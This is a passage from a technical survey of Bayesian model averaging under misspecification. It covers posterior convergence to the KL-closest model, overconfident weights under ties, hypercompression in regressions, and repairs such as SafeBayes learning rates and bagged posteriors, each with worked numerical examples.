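Yao and colleagues compared BMA with methods based on held-out data when the true model was a candidate. They simulated an outcome that depends on 15 predictors, which together explain 80 per cent of its variation. The first candidate regression used only the first predictor, the second used the first two, and so on, so the fifteenth was the true model. Every coefficient had a N(0, 10) prior. They tried sample sizes of up to 200, repeated the simulation 100 times, and scored the forecasts on 200 new observations each time.

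With large samples, nearly all the methods put their full weight on the true model. The exceptions, BMA and choosing the model with the highest marginal likelihood, predicted much worse than the rest. The more successful methods included stacking and selection by leave-one-out scores, which test a model's forecast of each observation after fitting it to all the others. Once the model has been fitted to that much data, the parameter prior has little influence on the forecast.

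Yao and colleagues blame the parameter priors for BMA's poor result, which lets defenders of BMA fault the priors rather than the method. Yao notes in *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) that listing the true model is not enough if the parameter priors are wrong. Here, the researchers' formula sets the coefficients between 0.11 and 0.76, while the prior favors much larger ones. In a comment printed with Yao and colleagues' paper, McAlinn, Aastveit and West defend Bayesian reasoning in a similar way for the open setting, saying that BMA fails there when people apply its rules blindly where the assumptions do not hold.

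For a second comment, Christopher Franck reran the simulation with intrinsic Bayes factors, using training samples of 1, 5 or $n-1$ observations. Larger training samples reduced the influence of the prior, but no version predicted substantially better than ordinary BMA. Franck concluded that stacking's insensitivity to priors was not the main reason for its success, and Yao and colleagues agreed that it was not the only one. But the test is limited, because five observations are too few to estimate 15 coefficients. Training on $n-1$ observations leaves only one for comparing the models, so their weights stay close to the model prior.

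The size of the coefficients also suggests that the priors explain only part of the result. The last predictor's coefficient is 0.11, about 1.6 standard errors from zero with 200 observations. If the estimate equals the true value, the Bayes factor is more than ten to one against including that predictor, and it would be about four to one against even under the unit information prior. Wide priors can therefore explain why BMA's weights did not settle on the full model. But leaving out the predictor lowers the log score by less than 0.01 per forecast, too little to explain a large gap in prediction.

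## Where does the posterior go when no model is true?

The calculation of how long a prior's head start lasts also explains why the weight gathers on the candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence, even when every candidate is wrong. Each independent observation changes the log odds between two models without unknown parameters by $\mathrm{KL}(p,q_2)-\mathrm{KL}(p,q_1)$ on average, where $p$ is the true distribution and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the models' forecasts. By the law of large numbers, the average change over $n$ observations tends to this value, while the prior's contribution, a constant divided by $n$, shrinks to zero:

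$$\frac1n\ln\frac{p(M_1\mid y)}{p(M_2\mid y)}\;\longrightarrow\;\mathrm{KL}(p,q_2)-\mathrm{KL}(p,q_1).$$

If the first model is closer by an amount $\Delta$, the odds in its favour therefore grow roughly like $e^{n\Delta}$. In a longer list, the same argument applies to the closest model and each of its rivals. Each rival's odds against the closest model shrink towards zero. Because the list is finite, the sum of these odds also shrinks to zero, so the closest model's weight tends to one. The closed setting is the special case where the truth is on the list and is therefore the closest model, with a divergence of zero.

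*The Bayesian Way* gives three conditions for this result: every model has some prior probability, every divergence is finite, and one model has a smaller divergence than all the others. A model has an infinite divergence if it gives zero probability to an outcome that can occur. Its weight falls to zero the first time that outcome occurs, which is harmless as long as another candidate remains. A tie for the smallest divergence is more serious because the weights may never settle.

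The result goes back to *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966), which showed that the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values called the asymptotic carrier. The set may contain more than one value, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any distribution over it. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does settle on a single value, again without assuming that the model is right. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents the same result for a person who has ruled out the truth. The person divides their belief between two possibilities, the signals come from a third, and their belief moves towards certainty in one of the two.

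Later versions relax the other assumptions. Observations such as monthly inflation figures depend on each other, so the simple law of large numbers does not apply to them. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, found conditions under which the posterior still converges. Chatterjee, Maitra and Bhattacharya (2017), in *A Short Note on Almost Sure Convergence of Bayes Factors*, used Shalizi's theorem to show that the log Bayes factor divided by $n$ tends to the difference in the average divergence per observation, even when the data are dependent and every model is wrong. Their result also covers infinite lists of models, provided that one model on the list attains the smallest divergence. This condition fails if the truth is a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and the candidates have means 3.5, 3.45, 3.425 and so on. Each candidate is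 closer to the truth than the one before it, so the posterior never settles on one model.

Families with infinitely many parameters need stricter conditions. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) requires the prior to put enough probability near the closest distribution and limits how rich the family can be. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the prior puts some probability near the closest distribution but the posterior does not concentrate there. These complications do not arise for the finite lists of models in most BMA applications.

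### Eight normal models

Yao and colleagues illustrate the result with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. They give equal prior probabilities to eight candidate models, none of which is true. The candidates are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means 1 through 8. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference of their means, so it is 0.4²/2 = 0.08 for the mean-3 model and 0.6²/2 = 0.18 for the mean-4 model. The next closest, the mean-2 model, has a divergence of 0.98 and soon loses its weight.

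The contest between the two leaders is easy to follow, because an observation $y$ changes the log odds of the mean-3 model against the mean-4 model by

$$-\tfrac12(y-3)^2+\tfrac12(y-4)^2=3.5-y.$$

Each observation adds 0.1 on average to the log odds in favor of the mean-4 model, with a standard deviation of 1. This average is the difference between the two divergences. After $n$ observations the expected log odds are $0.1n$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$. The mean-4 model leads whenever the sample average is above 3.5.

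| Observations | Expected log odds for mean 3 | Standard deviation | Samples in which mean 4 leads | Samples in which mean 4 leads by more than 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 38% | 11% |
| 50 | 5 | 7.1 | 24% | 13% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 16% | 10% |
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 2% | 2% |

The closer model's expected lead in log odds grows in proportion to $n$, while the noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so the posterior eventually concentrates on that model. But the noise is at least as large as the expected lead until about 100 observations. As the sample grows from 10 to 50 observations, the mean-4 model leads less often but is slightly more likely to lead by a wide margin, because the log odds spread out in both directions.

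If the sample average is exactly 3.4, the mean-3 model has a weight of 0.73 after 10 observations and 0.993 after 50. By then the committee's forecast has a mean of almost exactly 3, even though the data average 3.4.

Yao and colleagues also fixed the sample size at 15 and added more and more copies of the mean-4 model. The forecasts got worse because each copy adds prior weight to the same distribution, which is the problem George's dilution priors address. One extra copy gives the mean-4 distribution a head start of ln 2 = 0.69 in log odds, which raises its chance of leading after 15 observations from 35 to 42 per cent. With ten copies in all, the chance is 58 per cent. The copies do not change the limit, because about 23 observations offset a head start of ln 10 = 2.3 on average.

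### Models with free parameters

A model with unknown parameters contains many distributions, and its fate depends on the one closest to the truth. Let $\theta^*$ be the best-fitting parameter value in this sense, $K^*$ its divergence from the truth, and $\hat\theta$ the value that maximises the likelihood of the sample. *The Whetstone and the Alum Block* (2013), following the statistician Philip Dawid, splits the marginal likelihood, relative to the true probability of the data, into three factors:

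$$\frac{p(y\mid M)}{p_{\text{true}}(y)}=\frac{p(y\mid M)}{p(y\mid\hat\theta,M)}\cdot\frac{p(y\mid\hat\theta,M)}{p(y\mid\theta^*,M)}\cdot\frac{p(y\mid\theta^*,M)}{p_{\text{true}}(y)}.$$

The logarithm of the last factor is a sum of $n$ independent terms that each average $-K^*$, so it is $-nK^*$ plus noise of order $\sqrt n$. The middle factor is the extra likelihood that comes from fitting the sample instead of using $\theta^*$, and it stays bounded as the data grow. The first factor is the price of averaging over the parameter prior instead of using the best fit. For a model with $d$ parameters, its logarithm is $-\tfrac d2\ln n$ plus a constant, the same penalty that appears in BIC. Together,

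$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid M)}{p_{\text{true}}(y)}\approx-nK^*-\frac d2\ln n+\text{noise}.$$

The derivation needs a smooth likelihood, a unique best-fitting value that is not at the edge of the allowed range, and a parameter prior that is positive at that value.

We can compare the terms by adding a ninth candidate to the normal example, with an unknown mean and a standard deviation wrongly fixed at 1.3. Its best-fitting mean is 3.4, where its divergence is 0.058, which is 0.022 per observation less than that of the mean-3 model. With a normal prior of scale 10 on the unknown mean, it needs about 200 observations on average to overtake the mean-3 model. By then its closer fit has gained it 4.5 in log probability, which offsets the penalty of $\tfrac12\ln 200=2.6$ for one parameter and a remainder that comes mostly from the width of the prior. If its standard deviation were fixed at 1.5 instead,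 its divergence would be 0.128 and it would never catch up, even though it can fit the mean exactly and the mean-3 model cannot.

The penalty determines the outcome when a larger model gains nothing from its extra parameters. Suppose two regressions are both wrong, and the larger one differs only by adding a useless predictor. Their best-fitting distributions are the same, so the last factor and its noise cancel from the Bayes factor. The odds in favour of the smaller regression then grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$, as they did for the fair coin against the bent coin. *Additive Bayesian variable selection under censoring and misspecification* (2019) extends this reasoning to wrong models with concave log-likelihoods, such as logistic and Poisson regressions, and finds Bayes factor rates of the same form.

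### What "closest" means

KL divergence differs from ordinary distance. Suppose a coin lands heads two times in three, and the candidates are a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 0.82. The 0.82 coin's heads probability is closer to the true one, 0.153 away against 0.167, but its KL divergence is larger, 0.067 against 0.057, so the posterior weight goes to the fair coin. The 0.82 coin does worse because it gives tails a probability of only 0.18, and tails come up one time in three.

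The model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth also need not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Suppose two models forecast each day whether it will rain. Model A is right on 95 per cent of days and always gives its prediction a probability of 0.9999. Model B is right on 90 per cent of days and always gives its prediction a probability of 0.9. Model A makes half as many errors, but each one adds 9.21 to its log loss, so its average loss is 0.461 per day, compared with 0.325 for model B. The true distribution contributes the same amount to both divergences, so model B is closer to it by 0.136 per day. With equal prior odds, the expected log odds in favour of model B after 100 days are about 13.6, which corresponds to odds of more than 700,000 to 1.

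In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) traces this behaviour to the log score, which has no lower limit as the probability given to the outcome falls towards zero. Rare events and the tails of a model can therefore decide which candidate is closest, and removing one outlier can change the conclusion. In the normal example, typing 30 instead of 3.0 for a single observation would move the log odds by 26.5 towards the mean-4 model, and it would take an average of 265 ordinary observations to move them back.

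Other measures of loss lead to other targets. Jewson describes work by Jiang and Tanner (2008), who replaced the log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with the number of misclassified cases and proved that this improved prediction when the model was wrong. Counting errors in the rain forecasts would favour model A. The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella may care only about the number of errors, while an insurer who sets prices from the probabilities would lose heavily by trusting model A.

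The closest model can still give the correct answer to the question at hand. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian regression can learn the correct curve relating the predictors to the average outcome even if it wrongly assumes normally distributed errors.

### Does averaging still help?

Steel quotes George's 1999 claim that BMA is well suited to improve on a single selected model when every candidate is wrong. George reasoned that BMA can produce "adaptive convex combinations" of the models, which are mixtures whose weights depend on the data, and that a mixture can approximate distributions that no single candidate can.

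The normal example supports part of this. A mixture with weights of 0.6 on the mean-3 model and 0.4 on the mean-4 model has the correct mean of 3.4 and a KL divergence of 0.011, against 0.08 for the best single model. Stacking looks for such mixtures directly, while BMA only passes through them as the weight on one model approaches one. The table gives the expected loss per forecast, in KL divergence, for a committee of these two models and for a forecaster who uses only the model with the larger weight.

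| Observations | Selecting one model | BMA | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| 50 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.096 | 0.084 | 0.012 |
| 400 | 0.082 | 0.081 | 0.001 |

Averaging beats selection in every row, as George claimed, but the gain shrinks as one weight approaches one. The committee forecasts worse after 100 observations than after 10, because the extra data push its weights away from the good mixture. The combinations do adapt to the data, but they do so by shifting weight toward the closest single model.

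Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in an open version of their 15-predictor simulation, where each candidate model contained only one predictor, so all were wrong. With samples of 5 to 200 observations, BMA always predicted better than any kind of model selection. But they report that the advantage "vanishes in the limit since BMA picks up one model". Yao adds that this happens however close the other models are to the best one.

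The gain lasts longer when the models' divergences from the truth are closer together. In the normal example, the noise in the log odds matches the expected lead at $(1/0.1)^2=100$ observations. If the true mean were 3.45, the gap between the divergences would be 0.05, and the noise would match the lead at 400. In economics, where samples are small and lists of candidate models are long, the limit can be far away. Kaplan and colleagues' forecasts, for example, still drew on many regressions. George's claim is therefore most plausible for problems like these, but spread-out weights need not be good, since BMA scores each model alone and not by what it adds to the mixture.

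Steel finds it reassuring that theorems about finding the true model in the closed setting often extend to the open one, where the posterior weight goes to the best approximation. This helps an analyst who wants to identify the best single model on the list, but one who wants forecasts loses the benefit of averaging as the sample grows.

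## Can the weights be trusted when every model is wrong?

When one candidate is closest to the truth, it ends up with all the weight. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, study what happens when two wrong models are equally close. Their example is a fair coin and two models that give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6, each with a KL divergence of 0.020 per toss from the truth. The models start with equal weights and the tosses favor neither on average, so one might expect both weights to stay near one half.

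Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5, so after $h$ heads and $t$ tails the odds are $1.5^{\,h-t}$. A difference of 12 between the counts gives odds of about 130 to 1. Both weights lie between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the counts differ by 11 or less, but the typical difference grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

| Tosses | Typical difference between heads and tails | Datasets in which both weights lie between 0.01 and 0.99 |
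|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

After a million tosses, one of the two models almost always has more than 99 per cent of the weight, and each model is equally likely to be the one that does.

This would rarely happen in the closed setting, where one of the candidates is true. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.4. The Bayes factor in favour of the 0.6 model then averages exactly 1 over all possible datasets, so it can exceed 99 in at most one dataset in 99. The wrong model therefore gets a weight above 0.99 in only about 1 per cent of datasets at most. With the fair coin, one of the two wrong models gets a weight that large in 73 per cent of datasets of 1,000 tosses.

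Exact ties are unusual, but near ties cause the same trouble until the sample is very large. Yang and Zhu replace the 0.4 model with one that gives heads a probability of 0.42. This model is closer to the truth than the 0.6 model by 0.0074 per toss and will eventually receive all the weight. Yet in 14.8 per cent of datasets of 1,000 tosses, the 0.6 model receives more than 99 per cent of the weight. The chance of such a result stays above one per cent at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. Yang and Zhu conclude that the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable".

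The number of tosses before the better model's expected lead matches the noise depends on how differently the two models predict. If the 0.42 model is compared with the 0.4 model instead of the 0.6 model, the gap in divergence is still 0.0074, because the 0.4 and 0.6 models are equally far from the truth. But the 0.42 and 0.4 models give each outcome nearly the same probability, so one toss moves their log odds by only about 0.04, compared with 0.36 for the 0.42 and 0.6 models. The expected lead therefore matches the noise after about 31 tosses against the 0.4 model and about 2,400 against the 0.6 model.

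BMA's total log loss is still guaranteed to stay close to the better model's, but weighting the 0.4 and 0.6 models equally would give the fair coin's true probability of heads. After 1,000 tosses, BMA's log loss is on average about 0.018 per toss higher than the equal mix's, an excess nearly as large as that of either model alone.

### Good, bad and ugly limits

Yang and Zhu sort such comparisons by how the weights behave as the dataset grows. In the "good" outcome, the weights settle on the same sensible value in essentially every dataset. This happens when the models are identical or overlap at the best-fitting value. For example, suppose a coin is fair, one model allows any chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and another allows any chance at all. The narrower model's weight then tends to 5/6.

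In the "bad" case, the weights vary from one dataset to the next, however large the datasets are. Suppose we take repeated readings from an unbiased balance and compare two models, one in which the balance has a negative bias of unknown size and one in which the bias is positive. With plenty of data, both models estimate a bias close to zero, so they make the same predictions. If both assume the correct amount of noise, each model's weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and one model gets more than 99 per cent of the weight in 2 per cent of datasets. If they assume a third of the true standard deviation, this happens in about 44 per cent of datasets. Yang and Zhu consider this case less serious in theory, since anyone who looks at the estimated biases will see that the models agree.

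The fair coin is an "ugly" case, where one model gets all the weight and which one depends on chance. This happens whenever the models are equally wrong but make different predictions at their best-fitting parameter values, even if those values are unknown and must be estimated. For data with a variance of 1, Yang and Zhu compare a model that fixes the variance at 4 with one that fixes it at 0.39, with the mean estimated in both. The two models are equally far from the truth, and in large datasets one or the other gets all the weight.

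Yang and Zhu are mainly concerned with reconstructing evolutionary trees from DNA. Each candidate combines a tree with a simplified account of how DNA changes, so every candidate is wrong, including the one with the correct tree. Biologists who use Bayesian methods find weights of 100 per cent so often that many report only the lower ones. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species on a tree with one very short branch, let some sites change faster than others, and analysed the data as though all sites changed at the same rate. A wrong tree got more than 99 per cent of the weight in 3.8 per cent of datasets with 1,000 sites and in 16.6 per cent of those with 10,000.

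Adding the true model, a fair coin, solves the coin problem, so a defender of Bayesian methods can argue that the user caused the problem by leaving that model out. The equivalent for trees is to give some prior probability to a tree in which several lineages split at the same moment, which biologists may find implausible. Yang and Zhu add that the results are then extremely sensitive to the prior. They accept that how a method should behave when two models are equally wrong is partly a philosophical question, but argue that a good method should not depend so heavily on small errors in the model.

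### Why Bayes factors vary between samples

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, worked out how much the log Bayes factor between two regressions varies from one sample to another. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance that both regressions assume and $\sigma_*^2$ the true one. With g-priors on the coefficients, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln\mathrm{BF})=\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{2}\lVert H_1-H_2\rVert^2.$$

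Three things make it large, and the first is disagreement between the models' predictions. The vectors $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ hold each model's best approximation to the true averages, and the first term grows with the squared distance between them. In the earlier example of normal models with means 3 and 4, the predictions differ by 1 for every observation, so this term is $n$, which gives the standard deviation of $\sqrt n$ found there.

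Flexibility that the models do not share, measured by $\lVert H_1-H_2\rVert^2$, also adds variance. If two regressions have ten predictors each, all different and uncorrelated, this squared norm is close to 20, and the second term alone gives the log Bayes factor a standard deviation of about 3.2. If one regression adds a single predictor to the other, the squared norm is close to 1 and that standard deviation is about 0.7. Comparisons of regressions that overlap heavily are therefore less prone to overconfidence.

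The remaining factor is how much the models underestimate the noise. If they assume half the true standard deviation, each squared error counts four times as much as it should. For models without unknown parameters, this multiplies the log Bayes factor by four, so evidence of 10 to 1 becomes 10,000 to 1. The formula does not directly include how wrong the models are, but the predictions of badly wrong models can differ more from each other.

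Oelrich and colleagues tested a well-known comparison in macroeconomics. Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters had compared their model of seven economic time series, which many central banks use as a starting point, with eight restricted versions of it. Their published marginal likelihoods give one restricted version a weight of 0.99 and the base model 0.01, though Smets and Wouters continued their analysis with the base model. Oelrich and colleagues built 1,000 new datasets by drawing blocks of consecutive observations from the original series, and recalculated the weights for each. In 35 per cent of the datasets one model had a weight above 0.99, and five different models did so in at least one dataset.

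The nine models differ only in a few restrictions, so the formula for regressions does not at first seem to explain this result. A version for several outcomes explains it better, because a small difference between the models' predictions can have a large effect on the weights if it falls on a combination of outcomes whose noise the models underestimate. Resampled series are only a rough substitute for new data from the same economy, but a weight of 0.99 should not depend on which stretches of the data appear twice.

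The same test on a brain-imaging study of 25 people gave a similar result. The study had put a weight of 1.00 on the claim that sound enters a network of three speech regions through one particular region. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the participants, some samples gave conclusive support to a different region.

### When the posterior moves to worse and worse models

In the coin examples, a model that is even slightly closer to the truth eventually wins. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found regressions in which this may fail. Their candidate models use the first predictor, the first two, and so on, up to 50 or 100, and all assume that the noise has the same variance for every observation.

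The simulated data break only that assumption. For each observation, there is a 50% chance that the predictors and the outcome are all exactly zero. Otherwise, the predictors are random, and the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 1/20. The best candidate is the regression on those four predictors with a noise variance of 1/40. It has the correct coefficients, the smallest KL divergence from the truth and the smallest squared error.

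The posterior nevertheless moved to larger and larger regressions as data accumulated. With a maximum of 50 predictors, the committee's average squared error was about three times that of the best regression up to about 100 observations, after which the committee recovered. With a maximum of 100 predictors, recovery took much longer. In a control experiment with constant noise, the longer list made no visible difference. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with an unlimited list the posterior might never recover. They do not prove this for regression, but Grünwald and John Langford had proved it in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem. The result is consistent with the convergence argument for short lists of fixed models, because an unlimited list breaks the conditions of the theorems that extend that argument.

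The easy observations cause the failure, even though they lie exactly on the true regression line. In a version of the experiment with polynomial curves, the posterior did very well when Grünwald and van Ommen used only the noisy half of the data.

The variance of a Bayesian regression's forecast is the estimated noise variance plus a term for uncertainty about the coefficients. That term shrinks almost to nothing where the predictors are zero. A large regression fits the noisy observations closely, so its estimated noise is small and its forecasts are narrow at the easy observations, where the predictors are zero. Elsewhere, uncertainty about its many coefficients widens the forecasts. By averaging over coefficients, the large model imitates noise that changes from place to place, which no single setting of its parameters can do.

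Suppose the committee's forecast variance is 1/160 at the easy observations and 1/40 at the noisy ones, where its forecast is off by 0.15. Compared with the best regression, the committee gains ½ ln 4 = 0.69 in log score at each easy observation and loses 0.45 at each noisy one. On average it gains 0.12 per observation, even though its squared error is 45 per cent higher. The marginal likelihood scores the forecast averaged over a model's parameter settings, so a model can get a large weight even if every one of those settings predicts badly.

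Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a better log score corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. For an analyst who believes the models and the priors, the probability that the committee's total log score beats that of a parameter setting drawn from the prior by $K$ or more is at most $e^{-K}$. In the experiment, the committee's lead over the best regression passed 30 by about the ninetieth observation, which this analyst would have given a probability below one in ten trillion.

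Grünwald and van Ommen say that ordinary Bayesian prediction is fine for anyone who cares only about the log score, but fails for someone who wants the correct regression line, a small squared error or a reliable estimate of that error. Changing the prior did not reliably solve the problem. A g-prior did not help, and another prior helped only until the share of easy observations rose. Selection by BIC and several forms of cross-validation also had severe problems. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they deliberately chose a difficult example and did not know whether real data behave this way.

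Real data can also push the weights towards larger models because those models fit better. Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, fitted mixtures of normal distributions to the speeds of 4,215 galaxies, using subsets of 40 to 4,000. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to more components. The larger models probably did fit better, since a mixture with more components can follow any irregular shape more closely. The posterior behaved as the convergence theorem predicts, but an astronomer who wants to know how many groups of galaxies there are learns little from it.

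### A learning rate below one

One repair is to make the data count for less by lowering the learning rate $\eta$, which is 1 in BMA. The analyst raises the likelihood to the power $\eta$ before applying Bayes' rule:

$$p_\eta(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\;p(y\mid\theta)^{\eta}\;p(\theta).$$

With $\eta=0$, the posterior equals the prior. For models without unknown parameters, the learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the log Bayes factor. For models with unknown parameters, the analyst has to raise the likelihood to the power $\eta$ before averaging over the parameter prior, which gives a different result from raising the marginal likelihood to that power.

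Jewson describes a justification that does not require the model to be true. The ordinary posterior is the distribution $q$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{E}_q\left[-\ln p(y\mid\theta)\right]+\mathrm{KL}(q,\,p(\theta)),$$

a trade-off between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. The learning rate multiplies the first term. Multiplying a loss by a constant does not change which parameter value has the smallest expected loss, so the target remains the same and only the balance with the prior shifts.

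The right learning rate is sometimes easy to see, as when a model for normal data assumes a standard deviation $\sigma$ but the true one is $\sigma_*$. Wu and Martin (2020) consider this case in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. The ideal rate is $(\sigma/\sigma_*)^2$. If the model assumes half the true standard deviation, the log Bayes factor is exaggerated fourfold, and a rate of 1/4 cancels the exaggeration.

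A fixed learning rate only postpones the fair-coin problem. With $\eta=0.1$, the weights after a million tosses are as extreme as ordinary posterior weights after 10,000, so both models' weights lie between 0.01 and 0.99 in only about 9 per cent of datasets. A rate below 1 also slows learning when the models are good. At a rate of 0.4, it takes two and a half times as many observations to build up the same log odds.

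### Choosing the rate with SafeBayes

In practice, nobody knows the true distribution, so the analyst has to learn the rate from the data. The obvious method is to choose the rate whose forecasts have the best total log score. Grünwald and van Ommen show that this fails, because it usually picks a rate close to one. The log score of the mixed forecast is exactly what hypercompression inflates. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, changes the score:

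1. List some candidate rates. In the main experiments there were 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, calculate the posterior from the first $i-1$ observations.
3. Calculate the log loss of each parameter setting on observation $i$, and average these losses using the posterior probabilities.
4. Add up the averages over all the observations, and choose the rate with the smallest total.

The third step averages the losses instead of scoring the averaged forecast. Suppose the 0.4 and 0.6 coin models have equal weights. Their mixed forecast is 0.5, with a log loss of 0.693 whatever the outcome. The average of the two models' own losses is 0.714. Averaging the losses removes the reward for mixing, because the models' average expected loss can never be lower than the best model's. The total can be low only if the posterior is concentrated on settings that are good individually.

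In the regressions with easy observations, SafeBayes settled on a rate of about 0.4 in most runs and soon found the correct four predictors. It needed about twice as many observations to reach a given squared error as it did with constant noise, which is reasonable when half of the observations carry almost no information. Longer lists of models hardly affected it. When the models were correct, it did slightly worse than BMA. It takes a lot of computing, since with 25 rates and 100 observations it needs 2,500 posteriors. The proof that it works assumes that no model gives any outcome a vastly smaller probability than another model does, and regressions with normal noise violate this assumption.

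SafeBayes helps little in the fair-coin problem. The 0.4 and 0.6 models have the same expected loss on every toss, so the weighted average of their expected losses is 0.714 whatever the weights. Every learning rate therefore has the same expected total loss, and any difference between the observed totals is due to chance.

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing the learning rate by checking how often each method's 95 per cent intervals contained the best parameter value. When the models were only mildly wrong, all four methods did well. When the noise in a regression depended strongly on a predictor, only a method by Nicholas Syring and Martin stayed close to 95 per cent. It resamples the data and adjusts the rate until the intervals have the right coverage, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. In a logistic regression with a badly wrong curve, all four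 methods did poorly. The study did not measure forecasts or the weights of competing models, so its results are more relevant to learning rates in general than to their use in committees.

Newer work has not settled how to choose the learning rate. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) adds another method and cites Wu and Martin's finding that none of the methods they tested copes with severe errors in every case. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) estimates the rate from the data. In a simulation with a partly wrong model, the estimated rates predicted test data better than a rate of zero or one. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that a popular check, which compares the data with simulations from the fitted model, cannot distinguish between learning rates in standard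 linear regression with normal noise. It also cites a result that the rate barely affects a single model's predictions in large samples. In a committee, the rate still matters at larger sample sizes because it also changes the log odds between the models.

There is now some evidence that lower rates are needed for real data. *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) applied SafeBayes to models that explain a network's links by placing its members in a hidden space. The chosen rate was below one for every real network tested. The result covers only one special kind of model, but it partly answers the doubt about whether the problem occurs outside simulations.

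A single rate also treats all parts of a model alike. Jewson notes that it cannot, in general, correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) shows a similar weakness in the coarsened posterior, a related method that requires only that the model come close to the data. In one example, the data came from two skewed clusters, and the candidates were mixtures of normal distributions. BIC selected far more than two components. The coarsened posterior did well when both clusters were equally skewed, but when the skew was unequal, it split the more skewed cluster into several. In a March 2026 review, Jewson calls the field new and fast-moving and lists many methods without naming one as the best.

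### Averaging posteriors over resampled data

Another repair uses the instability itself. If the weights would change with a slightly different dataset, the analyst can calculate them for many such datasets and average. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, study this method, which statisticians call BayesBag:

1. From the $N$ observations, draw $M$ at random, putting each one back after drawing it.
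2. Calculate the models' posterior weights as though these $M$ observations were the data.
3. Repeat the two steps about 100 times.
4. Average each model's weight over the repetitions.

Huggins and Miller prove that when two models are equally close to the truth, the ordinary weight of either one tends to 0 or 1, each with probability one half. With $M=N$, the bagged weight tends to a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If $M$ grows more slowly than $N$ but faster than $\sqrt N$, the bagged weight tends to one half for any prior that gives both models nonzero probability.

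Their formulas also cover near ties. The table applies them to 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, with $M=N$.

| Result after 1,000 tosses | Ordinary weights | Bagged weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 against 0.6: one model gets over 99% | 73% | 2% |
| 0.42 against 0.6: the worse model gets over 99% | 15% | under 0.2% |
| 0.42 against 0.6: the better model gets over 99% | 59% | 5% |

Bagging removes nearly all the confident mistakes, but also most of the confident correct answers. It still forecasts better than BMA with the 0.4 and 0.6 models. Its average loss is about 0.007 per toss, against 0.018 for BMA, because its forecasts stay closer to 0.5.

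Huggins and Miller recommend $M=N^{0.95}$ as a default, which is about 700 draws from 1,000 observations. If the models are probably far from the truth and data are plentiful, they suggest $N^{0.75}$, or about 180. In their experiments on choosing regression predictors and reconstructing evolutionary trees, the bagged weights changed less from one dataset to another, and the best models received high weights more reliably. When a candidate was correct, the bagged weights were slightly too far from 0 and 1. The method takes about 100 times as much computation as ordinary BMA, although the repetitions can run in parallel.

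Bagging addresses the instability of near ties, but it probably would not cure hypercompression. Each resampled dataset still contains the easy observations, and large regressions still gain marginal likelihood from their mixed forecasts. Huggins and Miller's theorems do not cover hypercompression.

Choi and colleagues go further and stop using the marginal likelihood to compare models. They record each model's log loss on every observation, treat these losses as the data, and estimate each model's average loss and its uncertainty. For the 0.42 and 0.6 coin models after 1,000 tosses, the expected difference in average loss is 0.0074 per toss, with a standard error of 0.0115. An analyst would conclude that the data cannot yet separate the models, whereas BMA gives one of them more than 99 per cent of the weight in about three datasets out of four.

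The analyst then sets a tolerance and looks for the simplest model whose divergence is within it. To make the tolerance easier to interpret, Choi and colleagues express it as a share of the best candidate's improvement over a deliberately crude model. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, a simpler model qualifies if it achieves at least 95 per cent of that improvement. They also prove that the method remains stable when several models tie. The method is for selecting a model, though, and its scores are not meant as weights for a committee's forecasts.

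## Why did simpler ensembles beat Bayesian averaging in tests?

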